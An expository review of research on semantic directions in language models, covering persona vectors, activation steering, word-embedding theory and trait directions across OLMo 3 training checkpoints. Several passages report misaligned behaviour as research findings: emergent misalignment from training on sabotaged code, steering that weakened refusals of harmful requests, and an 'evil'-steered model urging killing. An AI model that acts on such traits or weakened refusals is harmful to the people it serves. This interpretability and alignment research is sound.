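# Whether the semantic dimensions of language models depend predictably on training, and what that means for controlling behaviour

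## What semantic dimensions are and why their dependence on training matters

A semantic dimension is a direction in a language model's internal space along which some quality of meaning or character varies, such as kind to cruel or honest to deceptive. A language model is a program that continues text, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers choose a body of text, an objective and the order in which to present the material, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the model does well at the objective. This procedure also produces the semantic dimensions. Researchers can find them after training and use them to change the model's behaviour. It is much less clear whether anyone could have predicted which dimensions would form, or whether developers can arrange the training to make a model kinder or more honest.

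### Activations and directions

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes how a language model processes text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an identity number, so "cat" might become 1777. A lookup table, called the embedding matrix, supplies a list of numbers for each token. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from the other tokens, so "bank" ends up with different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

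An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given piece of text. Activations change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Each layer adds its output to the list it receives, and the running total at each word position is called the residual stream. Because layers add to this total, a quality that the model computes early can still be readable much later, and a change that an experimenter makes at a middle layer can carry through to the end.

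A list of numbers is also a point in space. Two numbers fix a point on a map and three fix a point in a room. The residual stream of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from the company Meta, has 3,072 numbers at each position. Nobody can picture a space like that, but ordinary geometry still works in it. Suppose the activations for kind passages lie, on average, to one side of the activations for cruel ones. The arrow from the cruel side to the kind side is then a direction, and the distance of any activation along the arrow is a reading of how kind the passage is. If **f** is an arrow of length 1 and **z** is an activation, the reading is

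α = **z** · **f**,

which means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. With only two numbers, **f** = (0.6, 0.8) and **z** = (2, 1) give 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.

The dot product also compares the directions of two vectors, **a** and **b**. Their cosine similarity is **a** · **b** divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

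The idea that models represent qualities as directions began as an observation about older word-representation programs. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave a result near the numbers for "queen". Braun separates a weak version of the claim, that models represent some qualities approximately as directions, from a strong version, that they represent all or nearly all qualities this way. There is plenty of evidence for the weak version. Braun judges the strong version almost certainly false, because experimenters have found networks that store different classes of thing at different distances along the same line. A direction is therefore an approximation that fits some qualities better than others.

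### Finding a direction and testing it

The usual way to find a direction is the difference of means: collect activations when the quality is present, collect them when it is absent, average each pile and subtract. When the quality is a character trait, the result is a persona vector. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted a recipe by Chen and colleagues and applied it to traits such as "evil". They wrote one kind of prompt that brings the trait out and another that suppresses it. Asked about a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, a model in the evil condition might advise keeping the money and returning the empty wallet. With 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction they had 100 responses per trait. A second model scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded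 the responses that fell short on either. They then averaged the residual stream over the words of the surviving responses and took

**v** = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it).

Other methods mostly find similar directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the difference of means with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for finding the line that best separates two groups. The directions from the two methods had an average cosine similarity between 0.94 and 0.99 for compassion in two models and for honesty in one of them. For honesty in the other model it was 0.80, so that model's "honesty direction" depends somewhat on the method used to find it.

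Subtracting two averages always yields some arrow, even between two piles of text that differ in nothing important. The test of whether the model uses the direction is steering: add the arrow to the activations while the model runs and see whether the behaviour changes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scale the arrow to a fraction *c* of the typical size of the residual stream at that layer, μ, so that the same push means the same thing in different models:

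**h** ← **h** + *c* · μ · **v** / |**v**|.

If responses to neutral questions turn cruel when *c* goes up, the direction does causal work.

Steering is still imprecise. Braun found that its effect is positive on average for many behaviours, negligible for some, and the reverse of what was intended on some individual inputs. In tests on Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, a direction tended to steer reliably when the individual differences averaged to produce it pointed roughly the same way, and when examples with and without the behaviour fell into well-separated groups along it. Steering with several directions at once is harder still. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), the traits became fainter with each one added, and with four traits, most ways of combining the directions did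 not strengthen the traits at all.

### Twenty-eight scales and the word "winter"

Steering one quality usually changes others, and the clearest demonstration comes from work on the meanings of single words. In the 1950s psychologists began asking people to rate words on scales such as warm to cold or soft to hard. The ratings overlapped heavily, and three underlying factors accounted for much of them: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) looked for the same pattern in the embedding matrix, the lookup table at the bottom of the model, mainly using three sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

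They built 28 scales from ten pairs of opposites each. The pairs for a good-to-bad scale would include "good" and "bad", and "great" and "awful". They subtracted the second word's vector from the first, scaled each difference to length 1 and averaged the ten. They then placed 301 words on every scale by taking the cosine similarity between word and scale, and compared the placements with survey ratings of the same words by 1,750 Americans. About 24 people rated each word on each scale. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. That is a good deal of agreement, given that the vectors weren't built to record connotations and that people differ so much about whether a word is soft.

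The scales were also related to one another in the model roughly as they are in people. Many pairs were nearly perpendicular, with cosines under 0.05, but a large share had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. These cosines correlated at 0.76 with the overlaps between scales in the survey. Kozlowski and colleagues then used principal components analysis, which looks for the few combinations of scales that carry most of the variation. Three components accounted for 40 to 55% of the variation, compared with about 11% if the 28 scales had been unrelated. The components matched the psychologists' factors imperfectly. The first was plainly evaluation and the third was roughly activity, but the second was closer to vibrancy, running from "plain" to "spicy", than to strength.

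In their steering example, the researchers took the vector for "winter", added a vector about a third as long in the "beautiful" direction, and shrank the result back to the original length. They then asked the model whether it associates "winter" more with "kind" or with "cruel". The probability of "kind" went up, even though they had not steered along the kind-to-cruel direction.

A line of algebra explains why. Let **a** be the beautiful direction and **b** the kind direction, each of length 1, and let **w** be the word. The word's reading for kindness starts at **w** · **b**. After a push of size *s* towards beautiful it is

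(**w** + *s***a**) · **b** = **w** · **b** + *s*(**a** · **b**),

and **a** · **b** is the cosine similarity of the two directions. With a push of 0.35 and a cosine of 0.3, the kindness reading rises by 0.105. With a cosine of 0.05 it rises by less than 0.02, with perpendicular directions it does not move, and with a negative cosine the word drifts towards cruel. (The shrinking step changes these figures a little.) The algebra guarantees only that the reading moves. Whether the model's answers follow is something to measure, and they did follow. Across all pairs of scales the side effect grew in a nearly straight line with the cosine, and in the smallest model it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

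So it is hard to change one quality alone. Replacing **a** with **a** − (**a** · **b**)**b** subtracts the overlap, and the kindness reading then does not change. But beauty overlaps with many other qualities, and an arrow stripped of all of them may no longer stand for what people mean by beauty. Kozlowski and colleagues tested something close to this with a method by Park and colleagues that evens out the whole space so that directions overlap less. The method reduced side effects but also lowered the average agreement with human ratings by about a fifth, and they concluded that the overlap is part of the meaning. Braun treats entanglement as a nuisance for steering, while granting that some of it, such as the tie between toxic language and negative sentiment, may be inherent. Both views can be right, and steering has side effects either way. Braun cites a case in which pushing a model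 towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

The embedding matrix is only the input stage of a model, and it gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise inside the residual stream, 30 to 50% of the way up two Llama models, with 360 words and 32 scales. Agreement with people was better there, above 0.8 for the best scales. Pushing "piano" towards beautiful made the model more likely to call it soft, and side effects again tracked the cosine. Side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-weight model than in the 3-billion one, but the intended effects were smaller too. The larger model was harder to push in any direction, so its smaller side effects do not necessarily mean more precise control.

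Character traits behave similarly, though the arithmetic fits them less closely. In an experiment in *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model towards nervousness also made it more careless, by 18% of the increase in nervousness. The vectors for the two traits had a correlation of 0.60, which correctly predicted the direction of the change but would have overstated its size if read as the expected share.

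### The stages of training

All of these measurements describe finished models. The weights that produced them went through several stages, and a dimension might form, shift or fade in any of them. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes the data and intermediate versions of its models, which makes Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, a convenient guide to the order:

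- Pretraining: the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3.
- Midtraining: the same task on 100 billion tokens of selected text, chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge.
- Long-context extension: the same task on 50 or 100 billion more tokens, so that the model can handle long documents.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT): the model trains on example responses that it should imitate.
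- Direct preference optimization (DPO): the model trains on pairs of responses, which raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.
- Reinforcement learning (RL): the model attempts tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely.

SFT, DPO and RL make up post-training, the part that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the first three stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings. Not every developer uses every stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes SFT as giving a model form and preference tuning, such as DPO, as giving it taste, but says that people who build reasoning models and agents often leave preference tuning out.

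The imbalance in time and text fits the view in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, that a model learns to represent many sorts of character in pretraining because it has to predict text written by and about people. On this view, post-training then brings out and refines one of those characters, the assistant. Part of the evidence is that tools for picking out individual features in a pretrained model's activations usually still work after post-training, which they wouldn't if post-training had rebuilt the representations from scratch.

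Their view also explains why training on one behaviour changes others. Each training example should make the assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way, including in its other behaviour. The pretraining text reflects the fact that people who sabotage code tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, so a model trained on sabotaged code may become malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

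### The hope of a thousand dimensions

Some alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, have built a research programme on this coupling. They propose that a model has an intermediate number of coupled dimensions, perhaps a thousand, which form in pretraining, persist through the later stages and describe how different parts of its behaviour are related. They don't believe that getting a model's character right means settling each weight separately, which would be impossible in the largest models because they have trillions. Nor do they believe that all conduct follows from a single dimension from good to evil, which would leave developers only that one to set. With a map of the proposed dimensions, developers could aim for a good overall character with fewer and less exact training examples, because each example would also change related behaviours.

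The thousand is a guess at an order of magnitude. The word studies lend it some support, since they find a great deal of shared structure among qualities that could have been independent. But three components leave about half the variation among 28 scales unexplained, and a word's connotations are much simpler than an assistant's conduct over a long task. The structure may also be less compact in larger models. When Kozlowski and Boutyline analysed the scale directions themselves, the first three components accounted for over 45% of the variance in the small Llama model and only a little over 33% in the large one. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if that share kept falling as models grew, the structure would not stay compact in much larger systems. Dimensions learned from human writing may also describe a model less well once it is more capable than the people who wrote the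 text, and bad behaviour might move into dimensions that nobody is measuring.

### Regular, predictable, controllable

The hope rests on more than one claim about semantic dimensions, and the evidence for one often gets taken as evidence for another.

The dimensions are regular if they show a stable pattern when examined after training. Kozlowski and colleagues have good evidence that they do. They found similar structure in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, which come from three different companies, though the relationships were somewhat weaker in Llama and Qwen.

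To predict the dimensions, a forecaster would have to look at the planned data and procedure before the run and say which dimensions will form, how closely they will align and which of them later training will change. The survey of 1,750 Americans partly meets this requirement. It can be run without examining the model's internals, and its correlation of 0.76 with the model's geometry means that it accounts for about 58% of the variation in how the scales align. But it gives the same forecast for every model, whatever the training text, so a developer cannot use it to predict the effect of changing that text. None of these word studies varied the training.

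Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that this sort of forecast is mostly not yet possible. They compare AI development with industrial chemistry, where engineers control the ingredients and conditions and can predict the product. AI developers control their ingredients just as carefully, but they can forecast only a model's loss (its average prediction error), not its other properties. This is partly because many different settings of the weights reach the same loss but behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

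Better data does not necessarily remove the difficulty. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that assigns each solution a complexity λ alongside its loss ℓ. To a first approximation, after *n* training examples the theory favours the solution with the smallest value of

*n*ℓ + λ log *n*.

Suppose one solution is simple but slightly wrong and another is complex but right. For illustration, let their losses differ by 0.001 and their complexities by 10. With *n* training examples, the simple solution wins as long as 0.001*n* is less than 10 log *n*. This holds until about 117,000 examples, even if every example perfectly demonstrates what the developer wanted. The theory describes an idealized learner, not the procedure developers run, though Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think it is a useful guide to real networks. If they are right, a forecaster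 needs to know how complex the possible solutions are as well as how well they fit the data, and complexity is much harder to see.

Being able to predict how training shapes a model's semantic dimensions does not guarantee control over them. A developer might be able to forecast that training for warmth will also increase flattery, yet have no data that separates the two. Steering does not solve this problem, because it pushes a model along dimensions that training has already fixed, and traits that are entangled in those dimensions still change together.

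Control also does not strictly require prediction. A developer can train twenty versions of a model on different mixtures of data, test them and keep the one that behaves best, much as farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This works for the qualities the tests cover. The word studies give a reason to worry about the other qualities, because pushing a model along one dimension also shifts it along every dimension that is not perpendicular to the first, including any that the tests miss.

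## Word representations that can be calculated from word counts

Word-embedding models, the simplest language models, consist of little more than the lookup table of word vectors at the bottom of a larger model, with no layers after it. Training the best-known one, word2vec, makes the vectors of words that occur near each other in a body of text more similar and pushes the vectors of unrelated words apart. Researchers can now calculate very nearly where those vectors will end up from a table of word counts, without training the model.

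### From counts to vectors

The calculation starts with pairs of words. Let P(i, j) be the share of all pairs of nearby words that consist of word i and word j, and let P(i) and P(j) be the shares of the two words taken singly. If a text were a random scatter of words, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). The normalized co-occurrence matrix, M*, records how far each pair departs from that:

M*(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)].

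If a pair occurs r times as often as chance, its M* is 2(r − 1)/(r + 1). Two words that occur together twice as often as chance have an M* of 2/3, or about 0.67. An older measure, pointwise mutual information, is the natural logarithm of r, which is about 0.69 for the same pair. The two measures are close for most pairs but differ widely when r is very large or near zero. For words that never occur together, M* is −2 and pointwise mutual information is minus infinity.

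Such a table can be turned into vectors. Suppose it covers the words "ski", "sledge", "beach" and "surf", and that words of the same season occur together three times as often as chance and words of different seasons a third as often. M* is then 1 within a season and −1 across seasons. If the winter words are given a score of ½ and the summer words −½, every entry in the table equals 4 times the product of the two words' scores. This pattern of scores is an eigenmode of the table, and 4 is its eigenvalue, or strength. A model with a single number per word can reproduce all sixteen entries by storing each word's score times the square root of the strength. The stored numbers are then 1 for the winter words and −1 for the summer words.

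A real vocabulary has thousands of modes, and a model has room for only a few hundred. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which ones it keeps. They replaced word2vec's training objective with a close polynomial approximation and chose a weighting that reduces the influence of very common words. With those two changes the objective becomes

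(g/4) ‖**WW**ᵀ − M*‖² + a constant,

where **W** is the list of word vectors, **WW**ᵀ is the table of their dot products and g is a fixed number. Training therefore makes the dot products match M* as closely as the available dimensions allow. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, the best match with d dimensions uses the d strongest modes. The mth number in a word's vector is the word's score on the mth mode times the square root of that mode's strength. (Training may also rotate the whole arrangement, which leaves every distance and angle as it was.)

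Word2vec itself differs from this approximation, so the result needed a test. On two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, word2vec completed 68.0% of a standard set of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". Vectors calculated directly from M*, which took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, completed 66.3%. Vectors calculated from the logarithms completed only 8.4%, even though the two measures agree to within a few hundredths on ordinary pairs, because the best fit to the logarithms uses most of its capacity on pairs that hardly ever occur.

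The strongest modes are easy to interpret. In both the trained and the approximate models, the first three correspond to biography, government and geography, which are common subjects on Wikipedia. Much weaker modes have no obvious meaning. The semantic directions that researchers use for steering usually combine several modes. For instance, the average difference between pairs like "went" and "going" consists mainly of a handful of modes, many of which relate to history or change over time. As a model gains modes, these directions first become clearer, because the informative modes tend to be strong, and then noisier, because the later modes mostly reflect quirks of particular words.

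### Why differences between words line up

The calculation gives the vectors but does not explain why the step from "man" to "king" matches the step from "woman" to "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive the match by treating each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal, male or plural. They assume that each attribute multiplies the word's chance of appearing near another word by some factor, regardless of the word's other attributes.

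Logarithms turn products into sums, so the logarithm of each table entry is a sum with one term per attribute. The modes of that table separate the attributes, and a word's vector becomes a sum of one contribution from each attribute. Subtracting "man" from "king" therefore leaves only the difference due to royalty, as does subtracting "woman" from "queen". In this idealized language, the analogies hold exactly once the model has as many dimensions as there are attributes. They are also robust to substantial random noise in the counts and to the removal of most of the vocabulary.

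The idealized directions are perpendicular if each attribute is as common as its opposite, because every combination of attributes occurs as a word. The studies of antonym scales found that real scales, such as beautiful to ugly and kind to cruel, overlap. On this account, they probably overlap because the attributes tend to go together in the words people use. If so, a developer who wanted to separate two dimensions would have to change how the attributes co-occur across the vocabulary, a much larger job than adding a few counterexamples.

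### Months in a circle, years along a curve

Some qualities are matters of degree or position, and for these the theory predicts the whole shape that the word representations form. Researchers had noticed that language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a rippled curve. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace both shapes to a regularity in the word counts that they call translation symmetry, which means that the association between two words depends only on the distance between them along some scale. January and March, for example, should be about as closely associated as June and August. The months in Wikipedia fit this pattern well, and their association falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them.

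When the symmetry holds, each row of the month-by-month table is the row above it shifted one place. Moving the whole calendar along by a month leaves the table unchanged, so the table's modes must keep their form under a shift. Waves do, because a shifted cosine is a mixture of a cosine and a sine of the same frequency. The calendar wraps round, so only waves with a whole number of cycles fit into it. The slowest wave has one cycle a year and comes as a cosine and a sine of equal strength. With January at 0°, the pair of scores is (1, 0) for January, (0, 1) for April, (−1, 0) for July and (0, −1) for October, which are points on a circle.

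Faster waves are present too, and their sizes depend on how quickly the association fades. For many evenly spaced words with exponential fading, the amplitude of the nth wave is

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²)), with k_n = πn,

where σ is the distance over which the association falls to about 37% of its starting value, on a scale where the whole year has length 2. With σ = 1, or half a year, the first three amplitudes are 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. Variation goes with the square of the amplitude, so the circle accounts for about 59% of the total and the next wave for 16%. In three dimensions that second wave bends the circle into a saddle, like a Pringles crisp.

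The formula also makes predictions for hypothetical texts. If writers mentioned each month only alongside its close neighbours, so that σ fell to 0.2 (a little over five weeks), the amplitudes would be 0.54, 0.39 and 0.30, and the circle would stand out much less from the ripples.

Historical years do not wrap around, so different waves fit them. The slowest wave mostly separates early years from late ones, and the next separates the middle of the period from both ends. Plotted against each other, these two waves form an open arch, and faster waves add ripples to it. A weighted sum of a model's activations can recover a date or a latitude because enough waves added together approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/r when the sum uses r components. For positions on a map, which has two dimensions, they prove a weaker bound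 of 1/√r.

### How well the predictions hold

To test the shapes, Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from the counts in 3.37 million Wikipedia articles and compared the resulting curves with embeddings of the 25,000 most common words. The frequencies of the waves and their relative sizes matched, but the overall scale usually did not. The derivation treats all the strengths in M* as positive, while the real table has about as many negative modes as positive ones.

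Some years and months depart from the predicted shapes. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that those years don't relate to neighbouring years the way other years do. "May" sits off the circle of months because it is also a verb, and the researchers left it out when they calculated the axes for the months.

They then examined the activations of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months again formed a circle and the years a curve. With that context, "May" moved close to its proper place over successive layers, which is impossible in a model with one vector per word. The theory does not cover another pattern, in which 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations because the model reads numbers digit by digit. After the researchers set aside a first pattern that only marked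 state names with two tokens, the main patterns for the 48 contiguous American states varied slowly across the map, as the theory predicts.

The evidence from Gemma is weaker than the evidence from the embeddings. The researchers calculated the predicted curves from Wikipedia's counts, not from Gemma's training text, and for the states they chose the constants by eye. The predictions therefore match Gemma only in the general shape of the curves. This match is still impressive because the theory includes nothing about Gemma's layers or training procedure.

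### Deleting the months

A theory that derives representations from data should also predict the effect of changing the data. For example, a developer might try to remove the circle of months by deleting every sentence that mentions two months together. Karkada and colleagues simulated this by setting the month-by-month entries of M* to zero, the value for chance, and recalculating vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products were close to the original values of the entries set to zero.

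The information is still present in how often the months occur with other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more often with "August". December and January have similar relationships with thousands of such words, so a model that has to compress the table gives them similar vectors. Compression is necessary because a model with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the whole table, including the blanks. A model with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words has to use patterns that many words share, and the months' vectors follow those patterns.

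Karkada and colleagues checked the explanation by shrinking the vocabulary to the twelve months and a few helper words, again with no direct information about how the months relate. Ten strongly seasonal helper words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. With a larger pool of helper words, the error fell roughly as the inverse square root of their number, so halving the error takes about four times as many words.

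This robustness is general because the deleted entries are a small part of a large table. The strength of the seasonal modes grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, but the deletion always affects the same 144 entries. Korchinski and colleagues make the corresponding argument for analogies, where the deletion is larger because it removes every pair of words that differs only in the attribute being tested. With 20 attributes, their idealized vocabulary has about a million words. The modes then have strengths of roughly a million, separated by gaps of roughly 50,000, while the deletion can shift a strength by only about a thousand. When they blanked the matching pairs in Wikipedia's table, analogy accuracy hardly fell.

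Deleting the most explicit evidence for a dimension is therefore a poor way to remove it if the quality is spread through the vocabulary. The good–bad dimension is likely to be among the hardest to remove because it accounts for so much of the variation in word meanings. A quality that only a few words reflect should be easier to erase. For word embeddings, a developer can check which case applies by redoing the word counts without the passages in question, recalculating the modes and seeing whether the dimension is still there. Filtering text about AI out of pretraining raises the same question of how much of the association remains in text that the filter misses.

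The large amount of text about the world wars shifted the representations of the war years, but the curve as a whole kept its shape. This suggests that a developer can change the positions of a few words along a dimension much more easily than they can remove the dimension.

### What a model learns first

M* also determines the order in which dimensions appear during training. In the 2025 paper, Karkada and colleagues show that when the vectors start out very small, each mode grows along an S-shaped curve, almost independently of the others. A mode of strength λ takes a time of about

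τ = (1/λ) ln(λ/s²)

to appear, where s² is its tiny initial size. If s² is 0.0001, a mode of strength 10 appears after about 1.2 units of time and a mode of strength 1 after about 9.2. Stopping training early therefore has much the same effect as training a smaller model, since both leave only the strongest modes.

This pattern first emerged in work on deep linear networks, which have several layers but compute only weighted sums. An influential example is *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli. The extra layers don't expand what the network can compute, but they change how it learns. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* explains that the strength of a pattern linking inputs to outputs affects how fast a network learns it only when the network has at least one hidden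 layer. If the hidden layer is too narrow for all the patterns, the network learns only the strongest.

The order in which a model learns patterns depends on the training objective as well as the data. In *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), changing the weights in a squared-error objective made a simplified model learn all its patterns at the same time. Developers can also change the order through the data. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on simple coloured shapes and varied the contrast between red and blue. The generators learned to control colour sooner when the contrast was greater, and learned to control size sooner when the sizes differed more.

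The order in which a model learns things can affect its final representations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two facts about a string of 32 binary digits. The easy fact was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks became perfectly accurate on both, yet the easy fact accounted for far more of the variation in their activations. Teaching the hard fact first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Two networks can therefore behave almost identically but have different geometry because they learned the same things in a different order. So the amount of variation a dimension accounts for is an unreliable guide to how much a model's behaviour depends on it.

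### Dimensions that appear and then collapse

A dimension may also disappear after it has formed. Word-embedding models learn from words that occur in many contexts, and the overlaps between those contexts produce the geometry. A large language model mostly learns from long contexts that occur only once, each with a single correct next word. The theory of neural collapse, developed for image classifiers, predicts that under those conditions a network trained for long enough will place all its answers equally far apart. For example, a red circle would be no closer to a red square than to a blue star.

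*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows this happening in invented languages. In the simplest, each of 800 examples contained a unique identity number, a shade of red or blue and a variety of one of four shapes, and the correct answer was one of eight labels such as "red circle". Nothing in the labels indicated that "red circle" and "red square" had anything in common, but early in training the networks grouped examples by shared colour and shape, in some cases almost perfectly. After 10,000 passes through the examples, the grouping had weakened and the labels had moved towards equal spacing. The largest networks showed the strongest grouping early on and later came closest to equal spacing.

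Networks trained on two more elaborate languages, one with subjects and verbs and one with nested phrases, went through the same sequence, though the narrowest networks kept more of the early grouping in the nested language. Whether the collapse happens can depend on a detail of the model's design. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the rise and collapse in a very simple model that rescales every representation to the same length. Without the rescaling, the model reached the semantic arrangement and kept it.

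It is unclear how much of this applies to large models. Developers mostly show a model each piece of text once, whereas the collapse appeared after thousands of repetitions. The collapse was also generally strongest near the output, while the earlier and intermediate layers, where researchers usually steer, could keep their semantic structure. But the experiment does show that knowing the training data is not enough to predict the geometry, because the same data gave two very different geometries depending on when the researchers stopped training.

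### From word pairs to whole models

Much of what large models do early in training follows simple counts. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 saved versions of language models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. The models covered two training datasets and three architectures, the standard transformer and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. The researchers used three measures to try to predict the probability that each model gave a word: the word's overall frequency, its frequency after the four preceding words, and its similarity in meaning to the context.

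In all the models, predictions first followed overall frequency and then shifted towards longer sequences, while similarity in meaning mattered from early in training onwards. When models of all three architectures were trained on the same text in the same order, their predictions correlated at 0.93 or more from the 80th training step onwards. This consistency is encouraging for forecasting because it suggests that the task and the text matter more than the details of the network.

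Together, the three measures explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions early in training, when the models did little more than reproduce word frequencies. In the largest models, the figure later fell to not much more than half, around the time they started to do well on standard tests of ability.

The mathematical results are narrower still, because the proofs apply only to models that have one vector per word and learn from pairs of words. Karkada and colleagues note that the proofs do not explain how models represent hierarchies, such as animal, dog and poodle. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the approach towards hierarchies. Character traits such as honesty are even harder to explain this way. "The cheque is in the post" contains the same pairs of words whether it is true or a lie, so a table of word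 pairs does not directly record the difference.

The theory does not cover post-training either. For example, nobody has derived a counterpart of M* for direct preference optimization. The theory also does not account for the order of training. M* is calculated from counts over the whole body of text, so it is the same whatever order the text is in, but the networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained learned different representations when the order changed.

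## Character traits traced through the training of OLMo 3

The theory of word counts does not extend to traits such as cruelty or flattery, so nobody can yet calculate when a model will form a direction for one. Researchers can still look for these directions at different points in training, because a few developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 17 checkpoints from the pretraining and midtraining of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3. These ranged from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens into training, with most near the start. They followed four traits: evil (seeking to harm or manipulate people), sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear), impolite and humorous.

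### Finding a trait in an unfinished model

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so telling it to be cruel is of little use. The researchers instead wrote two descriptions of a character called Alex, one as a man who wants to cause harm and one as a man with strong ethics. They started a sentence about Alex finding a wallet, let the model finish it and calculated the difference of means from the continuations. They tested each direction by steering the same checkpoint with it on 20 neutral prompts, ten times per prompt.

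Steering could have crude effects. After 21 billion tokens, about a third of one per cent of training, the unsteered model continued a sentence about Alex's business competitors with a bland remark about Alex's products. With the evil direction added, it wrote that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them".

Any large enough push might disturb a model, so the researchers also tried random directions of the same length and directions calculated after shuffling the good and evil labels. Neither strengthened the traits much, and the real directions had three to ten times the effect.

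### When the traits appear

The first usable directions appeared after about 13 billion tokens, which is only 0.22% of training but roughly the length of 100,000 novels. The directions may have formed earlier. The method needs fluent continuations that express the trait, and the earlier checkpoints didn't produce enough of them to extract a direction.

The evil direction reached its full effect almost as soon as Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract it, while humour was barely steerable by the end of pretraining. They suggest that common and simple traits emerge first, since malice is widespread online and joking takes skill. This agrees with the theory of word embeddings, in which the strongest patterns in the data appear first. But the researchers did not count how often each trait occurs in OLMo 3's training text, and explaining the order of four traits after seeing it is much weaker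 evidence than predicting it. A better test would be to count examples of twenty other traits in that text and predict their order before looking at the checkpoints.

### How far a direction turns

The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, which puts them about 73 degrees apart. This is still far above chance, because two random directions in a space with as many dimensions as this model's residual stream typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. But a push of length 1 along the early direction moves an activation only 0.3 along the final one. The similarity rose steadily during training, and the directions changed most near the start. Some of the early difference may be noise, because fewer continuations passed the filter at the early checkpoints, which probably made their averages less precise.

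A trait can have more than one direction even in the same finished base model. For the evil trait, the researchers also extracted directions from dialogues and short stories. The directions from the three kinds of text had cosines below 0.5 with one another, but each made the model more evil, by an average of 10 to 13 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with the differences among these directions, a cosine of 0.3 across almost the whole of pretraining is a smaller change than it seems.

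The directions also differed in the kind of evil they produced. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the responses using the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to wounded pride, harm for the sake of an ideal, and sadism. Harm as a means to an end was the most common with every direction. The direction from dialogues produced very little sadism but more harm for the sake of an ideal. In the continuations used to extract the directions, sadism became more common early in pretraining. A developer who monitors "the evil direction" is therefore monitoring a particular mixture of these kinds of evil, which depends on the prompts and the checkpoint.

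### From pretraining to the finished assistant

Directions from the base model, including those from very early in pretraining, still steered the fully post-trained assistant, and directions from later checkpoints steered it more strongly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps these directions and mostly changes how strongly the model expresses them.

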